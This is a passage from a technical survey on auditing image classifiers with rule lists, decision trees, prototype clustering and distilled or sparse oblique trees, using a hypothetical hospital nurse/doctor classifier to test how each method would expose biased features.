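In a tree, the meaning of a split depends on the answers above it. If "long hair?" appears below "white coat?" on the "no" side, it applies only to pictures without a white coat. Some researchers present the explanation as rules instead of a tree. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a picture determines its label. In a rule set, each rule can be read on its own, and several may apply to the same picture.

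POEM produces a set of rules, such as "if bed, then bedroom". It names filters only after things in the photographs under study. Some rules are paths from a CART tree, and two other programs search for rules directly. In a test with bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, Dadvar and colleagues found that the bed rule applied to 19 per cent of the pictures, and the network labelled 99 per cent of those "bedroom". An auditor could judge a rule such as "if long hair, then nurse" on its own, and the same two percentages would indicate how many people it concerned and how often the network's label matched it.

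The rules can expose spurious features. In the test on coffee shops and restaurants, Dadvar and colleagues found rules that linked ceilings and the colour red to "restaurant", although neither is specific to restaurants. But to keep the set of concepts small, they drop every concept that played a part in fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures, and keep at most the ten most informative about the network's labels. If one nurse in 200 wore a headscarf, they would drop the headscarf, however strongly it affected the network's output.

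All the methods so far look for features that accompany a label. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, instead change the picture and watch the network's score. They blur everything except a few objects, and if the score for the class stays at 95 per cent of its original value or more, those objects are sufficient. A search then finds the smallest sufficient sets for each picture, and a second program combines them into an explanation of a whole class. For "bedroom", it begins:

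- a bed (26 per cent of the bedrooms)
- a wall and a bed (25 per cent)
- a wall and background (7 per cent)
- a wall and a sofa (5 per cent)
- a wall alone (4 per cent)

The rules form an unordered set, and a reader can ask why a wall alone should be enough. The blurring gives stronger evidence that the network uses an object than a correlation does, although a heavily blurred picture is unlike anything in the network's training data. However, the rules can mention only objects that are present, so no rule could show it if the hospital classifier took the absence of a necktie as evidence for "nurse". The objects must also be labelled already, so the search cannot reveal that an unlabelled object matters.

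Vasu and colleagues also build a single ordered list of rules for all classes. It agreed with the network on 74 to 76 per cent of pictures in a test with ten types of scene, but on only 50 to 53 per cent in a test with parts of objects. The ordering makes the list harder to audit, because each rule applies only to pictures that no earlier rule matches. An objectionable rule near the bottom may look unimportant because earlier rules already cover most of the people it would affect.

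Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, reduce the amount of labelling people have to do. In their bird and car collections, people marked parts such as "head" and "wing" on 15 per cent of the pictures, and a program copied the names to similar-looking regions in the others. In a separate test on 158 classes, the program assigned the right part about 84 per cent of the time. The method produces a list of rules for each class, such as "head and wing and beak". Rathore and Tadepalli stress that this list is not a surrogate model, because the same rule may hold for several classes. A reader therefore cannot tell from a rule for "nurse" whether the feature separates nurses from doctors. Another version adds spatial relations, such as "head above body", but leaves out relations to the background because Rathore and Tadepalli considered them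 uninformative, which would remove the evidence in the example of the hospital with the green wall.

*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no labelled objects. A small network first estimates how likely each class is from each patch of 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels alone. A larger network then classifies the picture using both the pixels and these estimates, and another program extracts an unordered set of rules. A typical rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look sufficiently like part of a 0 and one pixel to be dark.

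| Pictures | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Fidelity (per cent) | Pictures that no rule fits (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,825 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 22,233 | 4.0 | 76.6 | 24.4 |
| Happy or other faces | 7,277 | 3.8 | 91.5 | 16.0 |

When no rule fits a picture, Boutay and colleagues count it as a match. Excluding those pictures lowers fidelity on CIFAR-10 to about 69 per cent. Each rule is short, but there are 22,233 of them, too many for anyone to read, and an auditor would have to interpret the patches in every one. The rules also refer to fixed positions, which suits centred faces better than objects that can appear anywhere in the picture.

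### Who supplies the words

A patch shows what the network responded to, but not which of the patch's properties mattered. Balayn and colleagues give an example from ACE, a method that groups similar patches automatically. One group contained grey water, a grey shark's fin and a grey shark's stomach, and they could not tell whether the concept was the colour or the shark. In the hospital classifier, a group of patches showing long dark hair against a green wall would be similarly ambiguous, and only some of the possible readings would alarm an auditor.

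Pears and Sharma (2025), in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, named such regions themselves in a tree that classifies celebrity portraits as male or female. They retrained the last layers of a VGG-16 network, which left only two or three of 512 feature maps active. In each map they kept the brightest 5 per cent, drew a rectangle around each bright area, and measured its size and shape. This produced features such as "G3_G4_106_0_perimeter", the perimeter of an area from map 106 in the lower half of the picture. After looking at sample portraits, they gave the features in the tree names such as "lip and left cheek", "left eyebrow" and "neck". One rule classifies a portrait as male if the lip-and-cheek perimeter is above 105.305 and the eyebrow area is at most 7.5.

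The tree is small, global and 89.6 per cent accurate, but Pears and Sharma do not report its fidelity, so it is unclear how closely it follows the network. The concept names are also less certain than they seem. Map 106 highlighted the lower neck in one man's portrait, but both the neck and the long hair at the shoulder in one woman's. If a split on this map were named "neck", a reader would not suspect that hair length could affect the answer.

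Heat maps have a similar limitation, because they show where the important evidence is but not what it is. *CRAFT*, another method that factorises activations, tries to address this by showing the concept together with its location. SECA, a system by Balayn and colleagues, makes a heat map for each of a few hundred pictures. People then draw boxes around the highlighted areas and describe each one in their own words, for instance as "hair", "black" and "short". A program merges synonyms and turns the descriptions into a table with one row per picture and one column per word or combination of words. The user can test any column for an association with the network's labels, extract rules, or grow a decision tree if there are enough pictures.

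To test SECA, Balayn and colleagues planted biases in a classifier of male and female pedestrians. In one version, the women's pictures carried a date and the men's a date and time. SECA ranked "hour" and "minute" highest, with an association of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another version, all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, and SECA linked words for parts of the face to men and words for hair to women. Without a planted bias, the highest-ranked words concerned hairstyle. However, Balayn and colleagues wrote the descriptions for these tests themselves, knowing what they had planted, and someone who didn't know might have described the same image areas differently.

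Free description can also produce words that a prepared list might lack. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), the master's thesis from which SECA grew, includes the descriptions "pale ear" and "tan neck" for areas that mattered to a classifier of men and women. An auditor could use such words to test for skin colour directly. Soilis found that describing about 100 pictures was enough to recover features with an association of 0.4 or more. For features at 0.2 or below, describing more pictures led to more mistakes, so a weak reliance on skin colour would be hard to tell from noise.

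## A tree of object-part contributions

A split on "long hair" shows whether the concept is present but not how much it affects the network's output. The split could look the same whether the hospital classifier gives hair a tiny weight or more weight than the uniform. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* that an explanation should include how much each part of an object adds to the score. In one of their illustrations, a filter for a bird's head contributes 2.32 per cent and a filter for its feet contributes 0.72 per cent.

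To get such figures, they retrain the network so that each filter in its top convolutional layer responds to one part. They then compute each filter's contribution for every picture and group the pictures in which the network uses the parts similarly.

### Training a filter to find one part

The contribution of a polysemantic filter would be hard to interpret. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced a filter loss to address this. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which usually measures classification errors. The filter loss adds a penalty for filters whose responses are scattered over the picture or over several categories.

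The penalty compares each feature map with a set of templates. A map of 12 by 12 positions has 144 templates, one for each place where the part could be. A template has its highest value at its own position, falls to zero three steps away, and is negative further out. One extra template, for pictures without the part, is negative everywhere. A feature map fits a template well if its activations lie where the template is positive, and a map without any activation fits the extra template best. The loss is then

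Loss = − Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log [ p(x|T) / p(x) ]

where T runs over the templates and x over the feature maps that the filter produces for the training pictures. The value p(x|T) is higher the better x fits T. Apart from the minus sign, the formula is the mutual information between maps and templates, which is high when each map clearly fits one template and no other. Training therefore pushes the filter to respond at a single place in pictures of one category and nowhere in other pictures. Nobody has to label any parts.

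The modified network also contains a mask. It multiplies each feature map by the template centred on the map's strongest activation, then sets negative results to zero, which deletes responses far from the peak.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu checked the filters against labelled parts, such as the head, torso and legs, of six kinds of animal. They counted a match if the overlap (IoU) was above 0.2, a stricter threshold than the 0.04 in Network Dissection. On average, a filter matched its best part in 49.5 per cent of the pictures in an ordinary VGG-16, compared with 77.0 per cent in the modified network.

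Filters focus on one object part partly because the mask removes activation far from the peak. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a filter's activation lay near the peak before masking. The share was 57 per cent for filters trained with the filter loss and 37 per cent for those trained with the mask alone, so even a filter trained with the loss responds to much more than its part. They also found that many filters represent regions without a name, such as half a head or the area between torso and tail.

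### From gradients to contributions

In a network such as VGG-16, the top convolutional layer feeds into fully connected layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant. Between these layers, a function called ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero. For any one picture, each sum either passes through unchanged or becomes zero. Once we know which sums become zero, only multiplication and addition are left, so the score for a class is a weighted sum of the top-layer activations:

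y = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

Here y is the score before the network converts it into a probability, and the x values are the activations. Each weight g is a gradient, the rate at which y changes when its activation changes slightly. The contribution of an activation is g times x, and the constant b is the part of the score left after subtracting all the contributions.

Suppose a small network has one filter for heads and one for wings, and its next layer has two units. One computes 2 × head + wing − 1, the other computes head − 2 × wing, and the score for "bird" is the output of the first plus three times the output of the second. For a picture with a head activation of 3 and a wing activation of 2, the sums are 7 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the score is 7 and the formula for this picture is

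y = 2 × head + 1 × wing − 1

The head contributes 6 and the wing 2. In another picture the head activation is again 3, but the wing activation is 1. Both sums are now positive, the score is 9, and the formula becomes

y = 5 × head − 5 × wing − 1

In one picture, the head contributes 15 toward "bird" and the wing −5. In another, the wing's contribution is positive for the same network, so Zhang and colleagues compute a separate list of weights for every picture.

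Each filter produces a map of activations, which Zhang and colleagues sum to a single number. They average the gradients over all positions. They justify this by noting that the filter loss encourages a single peak in each map. But the summed activations times the average gradient usually differs somewhat from the sum of the products at each position, so y = g·x + b becomes an approximation. They also rescale each image's weights to a common length, so only the weights' proportions can be compared between images.

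Because a part's activation is a factor in its contribution, a part that produces no activation contributes nothing. As with the rules of Vasu and colleagues, a missing necktie could not appear as evidence for "nurse", but a visible one could appear as a negative contribution.

### Merging pictures into decision modes

To build the tree for a category such as "bird", the program creates one node for each training picture of a bird and attaches all of them to the root. Each node holds the weights of its own picture. The program then repeatedly picks two nodes directly below the root and puts a new node in their place, with the old ones as its children. The new node has a single formula for all the pictures beneath it:

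h(x) = w·x + b

To find w, the program first looks for the list of weights with the highest total cosine similarity to those pictures' weights. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. It is 0.32 for the two pictures in the example above. The program then removes filters that do little to reproduce the network's scores, using a small penalty for every filter it keeps.

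Zhang and colleagues call the result a decision mode, a typical way the network uses object parts to make a prediction. A broad mode might cover standing birds of various species, while a narrower mode below it in the tree might cover a single species in a particular pose.

The program chooses its merges to increase

E = [ ∏ P(xᵢ) / ∏ Q(xᵢ) ] × e^(−β|V|)

where the products run over all the bird pictures. P(xᵢ) is high if the current tree gives picture i a much higher score than it gives the training pictures in general, including those without birds. Q(xᵢ) is the same quantity for the initial tree, and |V| is the number of nodes directly below the root. Merging tends to blur the difference between birds and other things, which lowers the fraction, but it also leaves fewer modes, which raises the last factor. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1. Each merge then adds 1 to the logarithm of E through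 the last factor, so a merge pays off as long as it costs less than 1 in the summed logarithms of P. The program takes the merge with the largest gain relative to the number of pictures involved, and stops when no merge increases E.

E rewards having few modes and scores that set birds apart, but it does not directly reward agreement between the merged weights and those of the individual pictures. A merge can therefore do well on E even if it misrepresents why the network recognised some of the birds.

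Zhang and colleagues named each filter after an object part. For a collection with 30 kinds of animal, they looked at the image regions that activated each filter and labelled its part by hand. For two other collections, they gave each filter the name of the closest part on a short list, which for one set of birds was breast, forehead, nape and tail. A filter that responds to the tip of a wing would therefore get one of these four names. The contribution of a part is the sum of the contributions of all filters with its name.

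### Clustered reasons instead of questions

Unlike the decision trees in the previous sections, this tree has weights at its nodes instead of yes-or-no questions. To place a new picture, the program computes the picture's gradients in the network and, at each node, moves to the child with the most similar weights, so the tree can only sort pictures that the network has already processed. Each category has its own tree, in which each leaf represents one training picture. The tree for "bird" divides birds according to why the network recognised them, and it has no branch for other categories such as "cat". A survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), therefore describes the tree as "not designed for classification".

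The "nurse" tree for the hospital classifier might contain one mode in which hair supplies 40 per cent of the score and another in which the uniform supplies nearly all of it. This would show an auditor how much hair matters and for which nurses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention a real network that used features around the eyes to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and a list of contributions by part should expose that kind of error.

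However, like the rules of Rathore and Tadepalli, the "nurse" tree alone does not show whether hair separates nurses from doctors. The auditor would have to compare it with the "doctor" tree, whose modes may not match those of the "nurse" tree.

### Good answers, poorly matched reasons

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four older networks and three collections of animal pictures. Each network only had to distinguish one category from random other images. To evaluate each level of the tree, they connected its nodes directly to the root and ignored the levels in between. The table shows averages for VGG-16 on the 30 kinds of animal. The network itself was 96.7 per cent accurate.

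| Level of the tree | Nodes at that level | Accuracy (per cent) | Match of filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4 | 0.23 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0 | 0.30 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 88.6 | 0.52 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per training picture | 87.8 | 1.00 |

With about five modes per animal, the tree is only 2.3 points less accurate than the network. Accuracy does not measure how faithfully the tree reproduces the network's scores, but these are also fairly close, with an average error of 5.2 per cent of the range of scores.

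The last column compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution according to the picture's own formula. If a filter contributes 6 in the formula and 3 in the tree, the match is 0.5, and if the signs differ, it is zero. At the second level the match is only 0.23. The tree usually identifies the animal, but the contributions it assigns to the filters are very different from those calculated for the individual picture.

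The match improves further down the tree, where each node covers fewer and more similar pictures. Even at the 100th level, however, it reaches only 0.65, and the tree has about 400 nodes there, each with its own list of weights. A person could study five modes, but hardly 400 for every category. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in the general modes near the root because these give compact explanations, but these modes also match individual pictures worst. VGG-16 is not an especially bad case, since the match across all nine combinations of network and collection ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 at the second level and from 0.37 to 0.82 at the hundredth.

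The match at the leaves is perfect by construction, because Zhang and colleagues computed it on the training pictures, and each leaf contains the formula for one of those pictures. They also took the "true" contributions from that formula rather than from an experiment on the network, so a match of 1.00 would not rule out errors from averaging the gradients.

Accuracy falls towards the leaves, whereas an ordinary decision tree usually fits better as it grows. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method searches for what images of one category have in common and mostly leaves out other images. A formula derived from a single bird image may fit that image exactly and still give a high score to an image of something else.

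The estimates were much more accurate when totalled over whole parts. To test these totals, Zhang and colleagues did intervene in the network, removing the activations of all the filters assigned to a part and recording how far the score fell. On the bird pictures, the second-level estimates differed from this drop by an average of 1.3 per cent of the typical score, with the largest error, 2.8 per cent, for the breast. The totals may look so much better than the 0.21 to 0.47 match for filters on the same collection because errors in single filters can cancel when a part's filters are added together. The published formula also averages differences without removing their signs, so an overestimate for one bird can offset an underestimate for another, which makes the figures better evidence about birds in general than about any particular bird.

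None of these tests involved a network with a known bias, and nobody had to find an unwanted feature by reading a tree.

### What the method costs

An auditor cannot apply the method to a finished classifier without changing the classifier. Zhang and colleagues alter the top convolutional layer, add another one above it, and retrain the fully connected layers from scratch. The tree is meant to explain how the fully connected layers use the filters, so in an audit of the hospital classifier it would describe the retrained layers, which might rely on hair more or less than the ones the hospital uses.

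Retraining can also affect accuracy. According to Zhang, Wu and Zhu, an unmodified VGG-16 was 98.6 per cent accurate on the 30 kinds of animal, so the 96.7 per cent in the comparison above already includes a loss of about two points. But when one network had to distinguish six animals from each other, the modified VGG-16 was more accurate than the unmodified one, scoring 91.6 per cent compared with 89.7.

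Zhang and colleagues say the filter loss is incompatible with skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Each feature map then mixes the patterns of several filters, so a peak in the map no longer belongs to a single filter. The loss therefore cannot be used on residual networks such as the ResNet-50 that Chyung and colleagues explained.

The restriction to parts matters most for finding discriminatory features. The filter loss assumes that each picture contains a single object, and Zhang and colleagues cropped their pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background. Their lists of names contain only object parts. If a filter in the hospital classifier responded to the green wall beside a nurse's head, the closest-part rule would count its contribution towards "head", and the auditor would see nothing unusual.

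Skin colour is similarly difficult because it is a property of many parts and not a part itself. If the network relied on it, the tree could show large contributions from the face and hands, as one would also expect if the network recognised people by their faces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters are unsuited to textures. They add that in a network with many categories, each category would get only a few filters.

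### Later uses of the two ideas

Researchers have since taken up the trained filters and the clustering of reasons separately, and mostly without the tree.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend the filters to backgrounds. They object that the original loss produces filters only for small, ball-shaped areas. Their loss drops the templates and sorts the filters into groups. It rewards similar feature maps within a group and different ones between groups, so a group can represent a wing or the whole sky. Both losses can be used on networks with skip connections, but the original lowered accuracy more in a test on pictures of six animals. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 97.8 per cent accurate, compared with 96.9 per cent after training with the new loss and 93.3 per cent with the original one. With groups for background regions, a tree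 of contributions could in principle include the green wall, although the network would still need retraining.

Other researchers cluster the reasons for a network's predictions without modifying the network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presents SpRAy, which computes a heat map for each of many pictures and then groups similar maps. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. The work is well known for finding a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which no list of horse parts would have included.

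*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents PCX, a method that comes closer to decision modes. PCX computes how much each neuron contributes to a prediction and groups the pictures of a class by these contributions. The centre of each group is a prototype, which represents one strategy of the network. PCX works on ordinary networks, including residual ones, and shows the meaning of a neuron through example pictures instead of a part name. In networks trained on ImageNet, it showed that a watermark covering the whole picture was the most characteristic feature of the class "carton". It also found dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences.

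Tests by Dreyer and colleagues support the decision of Zhang and colleagues to cluster contributions instead of activations. The tests used groups of eight similar animal classes and assigned each new picture to the class with the closest prototype. Depending on the network, 56 to 71 per cent of pictures went to the right class using contributions, compared with 25 to 42 per cent using activations.

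The number of groups is again a compromise, because more prototypes described the pictures better but varied more when Dreyer and colleagues recomputed them on other subsets of the data. Some pictures in the "carton" class showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cat as evidence for "carton". These pictures were outliers at first and got their own prototype only when the number of prototypes increased. If the hospital classifier used a different strategy for a small group of nurses, a summary with few prototypes could miss it in the same way.

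Clustering by reasons remains in use. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes a map that places pictures close together if the same concepts were important for their labels. The map helps trace the strategies behind wrong answers. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies PCX to networks that outline or locate objects, and flags a new prediction as an outlier if it is unlike every prototype.

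Small groups are still a problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to find groups of pictures where a classifier relied on a misleading feature. They deliberately made the test hard by using little data and very few pictures that broke the misleading pattern. SpRAy struggled when the groups were very unequal in size or the features were complex. An auditor of the hospital classifier could easily face both conditions if the training pictures included few women doctors and the network recognised them by a combination of hair, face and clothing.

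## Trees in place of the network's final layers

The trees described so far start from units that a person can interpret, but most of them match the network's predictions only loosely. CNN2DT's tree disagreed with its network on one picture in four, and TreeICE's trees disagreed on about one in five. Other researchers think a tree is worth reading only if it behaves like the network, so they fit it to the network's own unnamed features and then try to interpret those features.

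The argument for putting fidelity before readability is that poor fidelity is harder to repair. Someone may still work out what the obscure splits in a faithful tree stand for, but better names cannot fix an unfaithful tree, because it describes a classifier that nobody uses. For the hospital classifier, such a tree could include a split on long hair that the network does not need, or omit one that it does. Fidelity is also quicker to check, since a computer can count matching labels in seconds, while a person has to judge whether a patch shows hair or a wall. But an auditor gains nothing from a tree that nobody can read, however faithful it is, so the approach needs small trees and a way to test them that does not rely on describing their splits in words.

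### Soft trees on raw pixels

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, start from a pessimistic view of reading networks. The effect of one hidden unit depends on all the other units in its layer, so they suggest giving up on the units and using the network only as a teacher. The pupil is a tree whose inputs are pixels, but each node weighs all the pixels at once. Node i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and a constant bᵢ. The probability that a picture x takes the right-hand branch is

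pᵢ(x) = σ(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88 and −2 becomes about 0.12. A picture therefore follows both branches at every node, each with its own probability, which is why the tree is called soft. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so a picture that takes one branch with probability 0.88 and the next with 0.5 reaches its leaf with probability 0.44. Each leaf holds a list of class probabilities that is the same for every picture.

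A soft tree is easier to train than an ordinary one. In an ordinary tree, a small change to a split either has no effect or abruptly sends a picture down the other branch. In a soft tree, small changes to the weights cause small changes in the output, so a program can adjust all the nodes together, as it does with a network, instead of fixing one split at a time. Frosst and Hinton found that some nodes got stuck sending almost everything down one branch. To prevent this, they added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches and halved its strength with each level down the tree.

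A soft tree can predict by averaging all its leaves or by using only the most probable one. Averaging was marginally more accurate, but it makes every filter in the tree part of every explanation. Frosst and Hinton chose the most probable leaf, so that only the filters along a single path explain a prediction.

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A CNN reached an accuracy of 99.21 per cent, while a soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45 per cent when trained on the true labels. Training the tree on a mix of the true labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76 per cent, about halfway to the network's. The predictions help because one such as "3 with probability 0.9, 8 with probability 0.1" contains more information than the label "3" alone. This technique, known as distillation, also raised the tree's accuracy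 on positions from the board game Connect Four, from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. Because they intend the tree to replace the network, they report its accuracy rather than how often its predictions match the network's.

The filters in the digit tree are easy to read because one can print their weights as a picture. In a tree of depth four, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3 from 8, and its filter gives weight to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the filter at the root separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

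Such templates work for pictures of digits and for boards because a given pixel or square always means much the same thing. They fail on photographs, where a pixel's meaning varies from image to image, for the same reason that questions about single pixels fail. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, attribute the modest accuracy of such trees to the limited power of the templates. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, note that trees of this kind perform poorly on standard image tasks.

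### Splits on a few of the network's features

Hada and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change its inputs. As in CNN2DT, the tree stands in only for the layers that turn features into a class, here those after the last convolutional layer. But a split in CNN2DT tests a single neuron, whereas here a picture with the list of features z goes to the right-hand branch if

w·z + b ≥ 0

and to the left otherwise. Each split has its own list of weights w and its own constant b. Trees with such splits are called oblique. On a chart with one feature on each axis, a test of a single feature draws a horizontal or vertical line, while a weighted sum can draw a slanted one. If a network answers "car" whenever feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, an oblique tree needs one split, z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0. An ordinary tree has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase of many small steps.

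An oblique split on thousands of features would be accurate but hopeless to read, so Hada and colleagues want most of the weights to be exactly zero. They look for the tree T that minimises

E = Σ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum runs over the training pictures and measures how badly the tree's answers fit the labels y. The second runs over the splits and adds up the absolute values of their weights (the L1 norm). The user chooses λ, which sets how much each unit of weight adds to the total. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5, so it reduces the total only if it lowers the first sum by more than that. A penalty on squared weights would add almost nothing for very small weights, and the tree would keep thousands of them.

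They minimise E with tree alternating optimisation, an algorithm that Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali presented in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (2018). It starts from a complete tree, possibly with random weights, and improves one node at a time while the others stay fixed.

Suppose 100 pictures reach a certain split. For each one, the program tries both branches and notes the label the tree would give in each case. Perhaps 40 pictures get the correct label only if they go left and 35 only if they go right. Another 20 get it either way, and 5 get it neither way. These last 25 do not matter, since no choice at this split can change whether the tree is right about them. The program then has to separate the 40 from the 35 with a weighted sum of a few features, a two-class problem that standard software solves well. At a leaf,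 the program chooses the most common label among the pictures that arrive there.

Alternating optimisation can improve all the nodes at one depth at once, because no two of them receive the same image. It works from the bottom level up to the root and then starts again. Unlike CART, which is greedy, it revisits every split with the branches below already in place, and it tries to reduce the tree's classification errors directly.

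The penalty also shrinks the tree. If it forces all the weights of a split to zero, the split sends every image the same way and the program can remove it. The resulting tree is not guaranteed to be the best possible one, but Hada and colleagues got very similar results when they started from five different random trees.

### How closely the trees follow VGG16

The main test used a VGG16 network that Hada and colleagues had retrained to sort images into 16 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, bald eagle, school bus and coral reef. Each class had 1,000 training images and 200 test images. The last convolutional layer produced 8,192 features, the outputs of 512 filters at 16 positions in the image. The table compares the network's final layers with trees fitted to the same features.

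| Classifier | λ | Nodes | Features used | Test error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's final layers | – | – | 8,192 | 6.79 |
| Sparse oblique tree | 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62 |
| Sparse oblique tree | 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90 |
| Sparse oblique tree | 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.56 |
| CART tree | – | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2 |

Hada and colleagues chose the tree with 39 nodes to stand in for the network. It makes about one more mistake per hundred images than the network, while using a sixth of the features. The tree with 31 nodes has 15 splits and one leaf for each class, so it cannot be smaller without leaving out a class. The CART tree, which tests one feature per split, is 54 levels deep and misclassifies about a fifth of the images. This contrast supports their claim that conventional trees fail on modern networks because of the form of their splits and the greedy search used to build them,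 not because trees are unsuitable in principle.

The trees are hard to read despite their low node counts. The 39-node tree has 19 splits for its 1,366 features, so the average split uses at least 72 of them. Even the 31-node tree uses at least 27 per split. Each feature is the unnamed output of one filter at one position, so a reader can follow the tree's shape but sees only a list of numbers at each split.

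The table also gives errors but not fidelity. The 39-node tree and the network could agree on as many as 98.9 per cent of the test pictures, if the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, or as few as 85.3 per cent, if they never went wrong on the same picture. Hada and colleagues show a grid of how often each of the network's labels coincides with each of the tree's, and they describe the two sets of labels as almost identical. That suggests agreement near the top of the range, but they do not give a figure.

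Hada and colleagues trained their tree on the true labels rather than the network's, which is unusual for a surrogate. They consider the two choices equivalent because the network is wrong on only 0.2 per cent of the training pictures, or about 32 out of 16,000.

The argument holds for the training pictures, but in an audit the tree may not reproduce the network's mistakes on new pictures. The tree had almost no examples of the network's mistakes to learn from, although the network made about 217 mistakes on the 3,200 test pictures. If the hospital classifier labelled its training portraits almost perfectly but mislabelled new portraits of women doctors, a tree grown in this way would not be especially likely to mislabel the same women. An auditor could avoid this problem by training the tree on the labels the network gives to new pictures.

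In a second experiment, on MNIST, a small CNN called LeNet5 had an error of 0.61 per cent, and a sparse oblique tree with 27 nodes on its features had an error of 1.67 per cent. The same kind of tree on raw pixels needed 75 nodes and had an error of 5.69 per cent. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree, which also worked on pixels but learned from a network's predictions, had an error of 3.24 per cent. The methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that using a network's features improves a tree's accuracy more than learning from the network's predictions.

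The splits have no names, but the shape of the tree can suggest what the network relies on. In the 31-node tree, one branch holds the warplane, airliner, school bus, fire engine and sports car. Another holds the container ship and speedboat with the killer whale, bald eagle and coral reef. The goldfish, which the training pictures show in bowls, is far from the other sea life. Hada and colleagues infer that the network separates classes largely by their surroundings, and suggest that it might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. This reading is plausible, but they did not test it, and things that share surroundings often share shapes and colours too.

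An auditor would get no such hint from the hospital classifier. It has only two classes, so the smallest possible tree has a single split, with "doctor" on one side and "nurse" on the other. A weaker penalty might leave several leaves per class, and the pictures in each leaf might then share a visible feature.

### Silencing features as a check on the tree

The tree may give a feature a large weight even when the network does not, so an explanation based on the tree may not describe the network. Hada and colleagues raise this objection and address it with an experiment. They set the features that a split relies on to zero in the network and check whether its output changes as the tree predicts.

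Suppose a split in a tree for the hospital classifier computes

0.6 × a + 0.3 × b − 0.5 × c

and sends a portrait towards "nurse" if the result is positive and towards "doctor" if it is negative. The features a, b and c come out of a ReLU, so they are never below zero. If we silence a and b, the sum can no longer be positive, and no portrait can reach "nurse" in the tree. (The constant b of the general formula can be ignored, because it was practically zero in all the trees that Hada and colleagues trained.) For the tree, this follows from arithmetic. The network's own final layers were trained without any tree, so the real test is whether they also stop answering "nurse" when they receive the altered features. If they do, then a and b matter to the network and not only to its stand-in.

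Hada and colleagues made three kinds of prediction from the 39-node tree and tested them on all the pictures:

- Pictures of one class should move to the class beside it in the tree. In the pairs they show, most pictures did, while a small share ended up in some third class.
- The network should stop giving a certain label. This worked for most of the 16 classes, but better for some than for others.
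- Every picture should get the same chosen label. This worked for all 16 classes.

They report that the network behaves like the tree "most of the times" and show the details in coloured grids, but give no overall percentage. The predictions held slightly better on the training pictures than on the test pictures. A typical change depended on about 200 of the 8,192 features, or about 40 of 800 in the digit network. In a further test, they silenced the 83 per cent of features that the tree does not use, and the network classified as well as before.

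The comparisons with other stand-ins are the most convincing part because they show that the check can fail. Hada and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per class, and made it about as sparse as the tree. Its error was 9.84 per cent, not far from the tree's 7.90. But when they used its weights to choose the features for a class, the attempt to give every picture that class's label failed for all 16 classes. It also failed with the CART tree. A stand-in can predict the right labels fairly well and still identify the wrong features, and measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed this.

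Another control tested how VGG16 distributes the evidence for a class across its features. The researchers mixed all 8,192 features together without losing information and fitted trees to the mixtures. A tree on 335 mixtures had an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 9.56 per cent for the tree on 408 of the original features. VGG16 thus seems to keep the evidence for a class in small groups of features. Bau and colleagues' experiment with random mixtures provided similar evidence.

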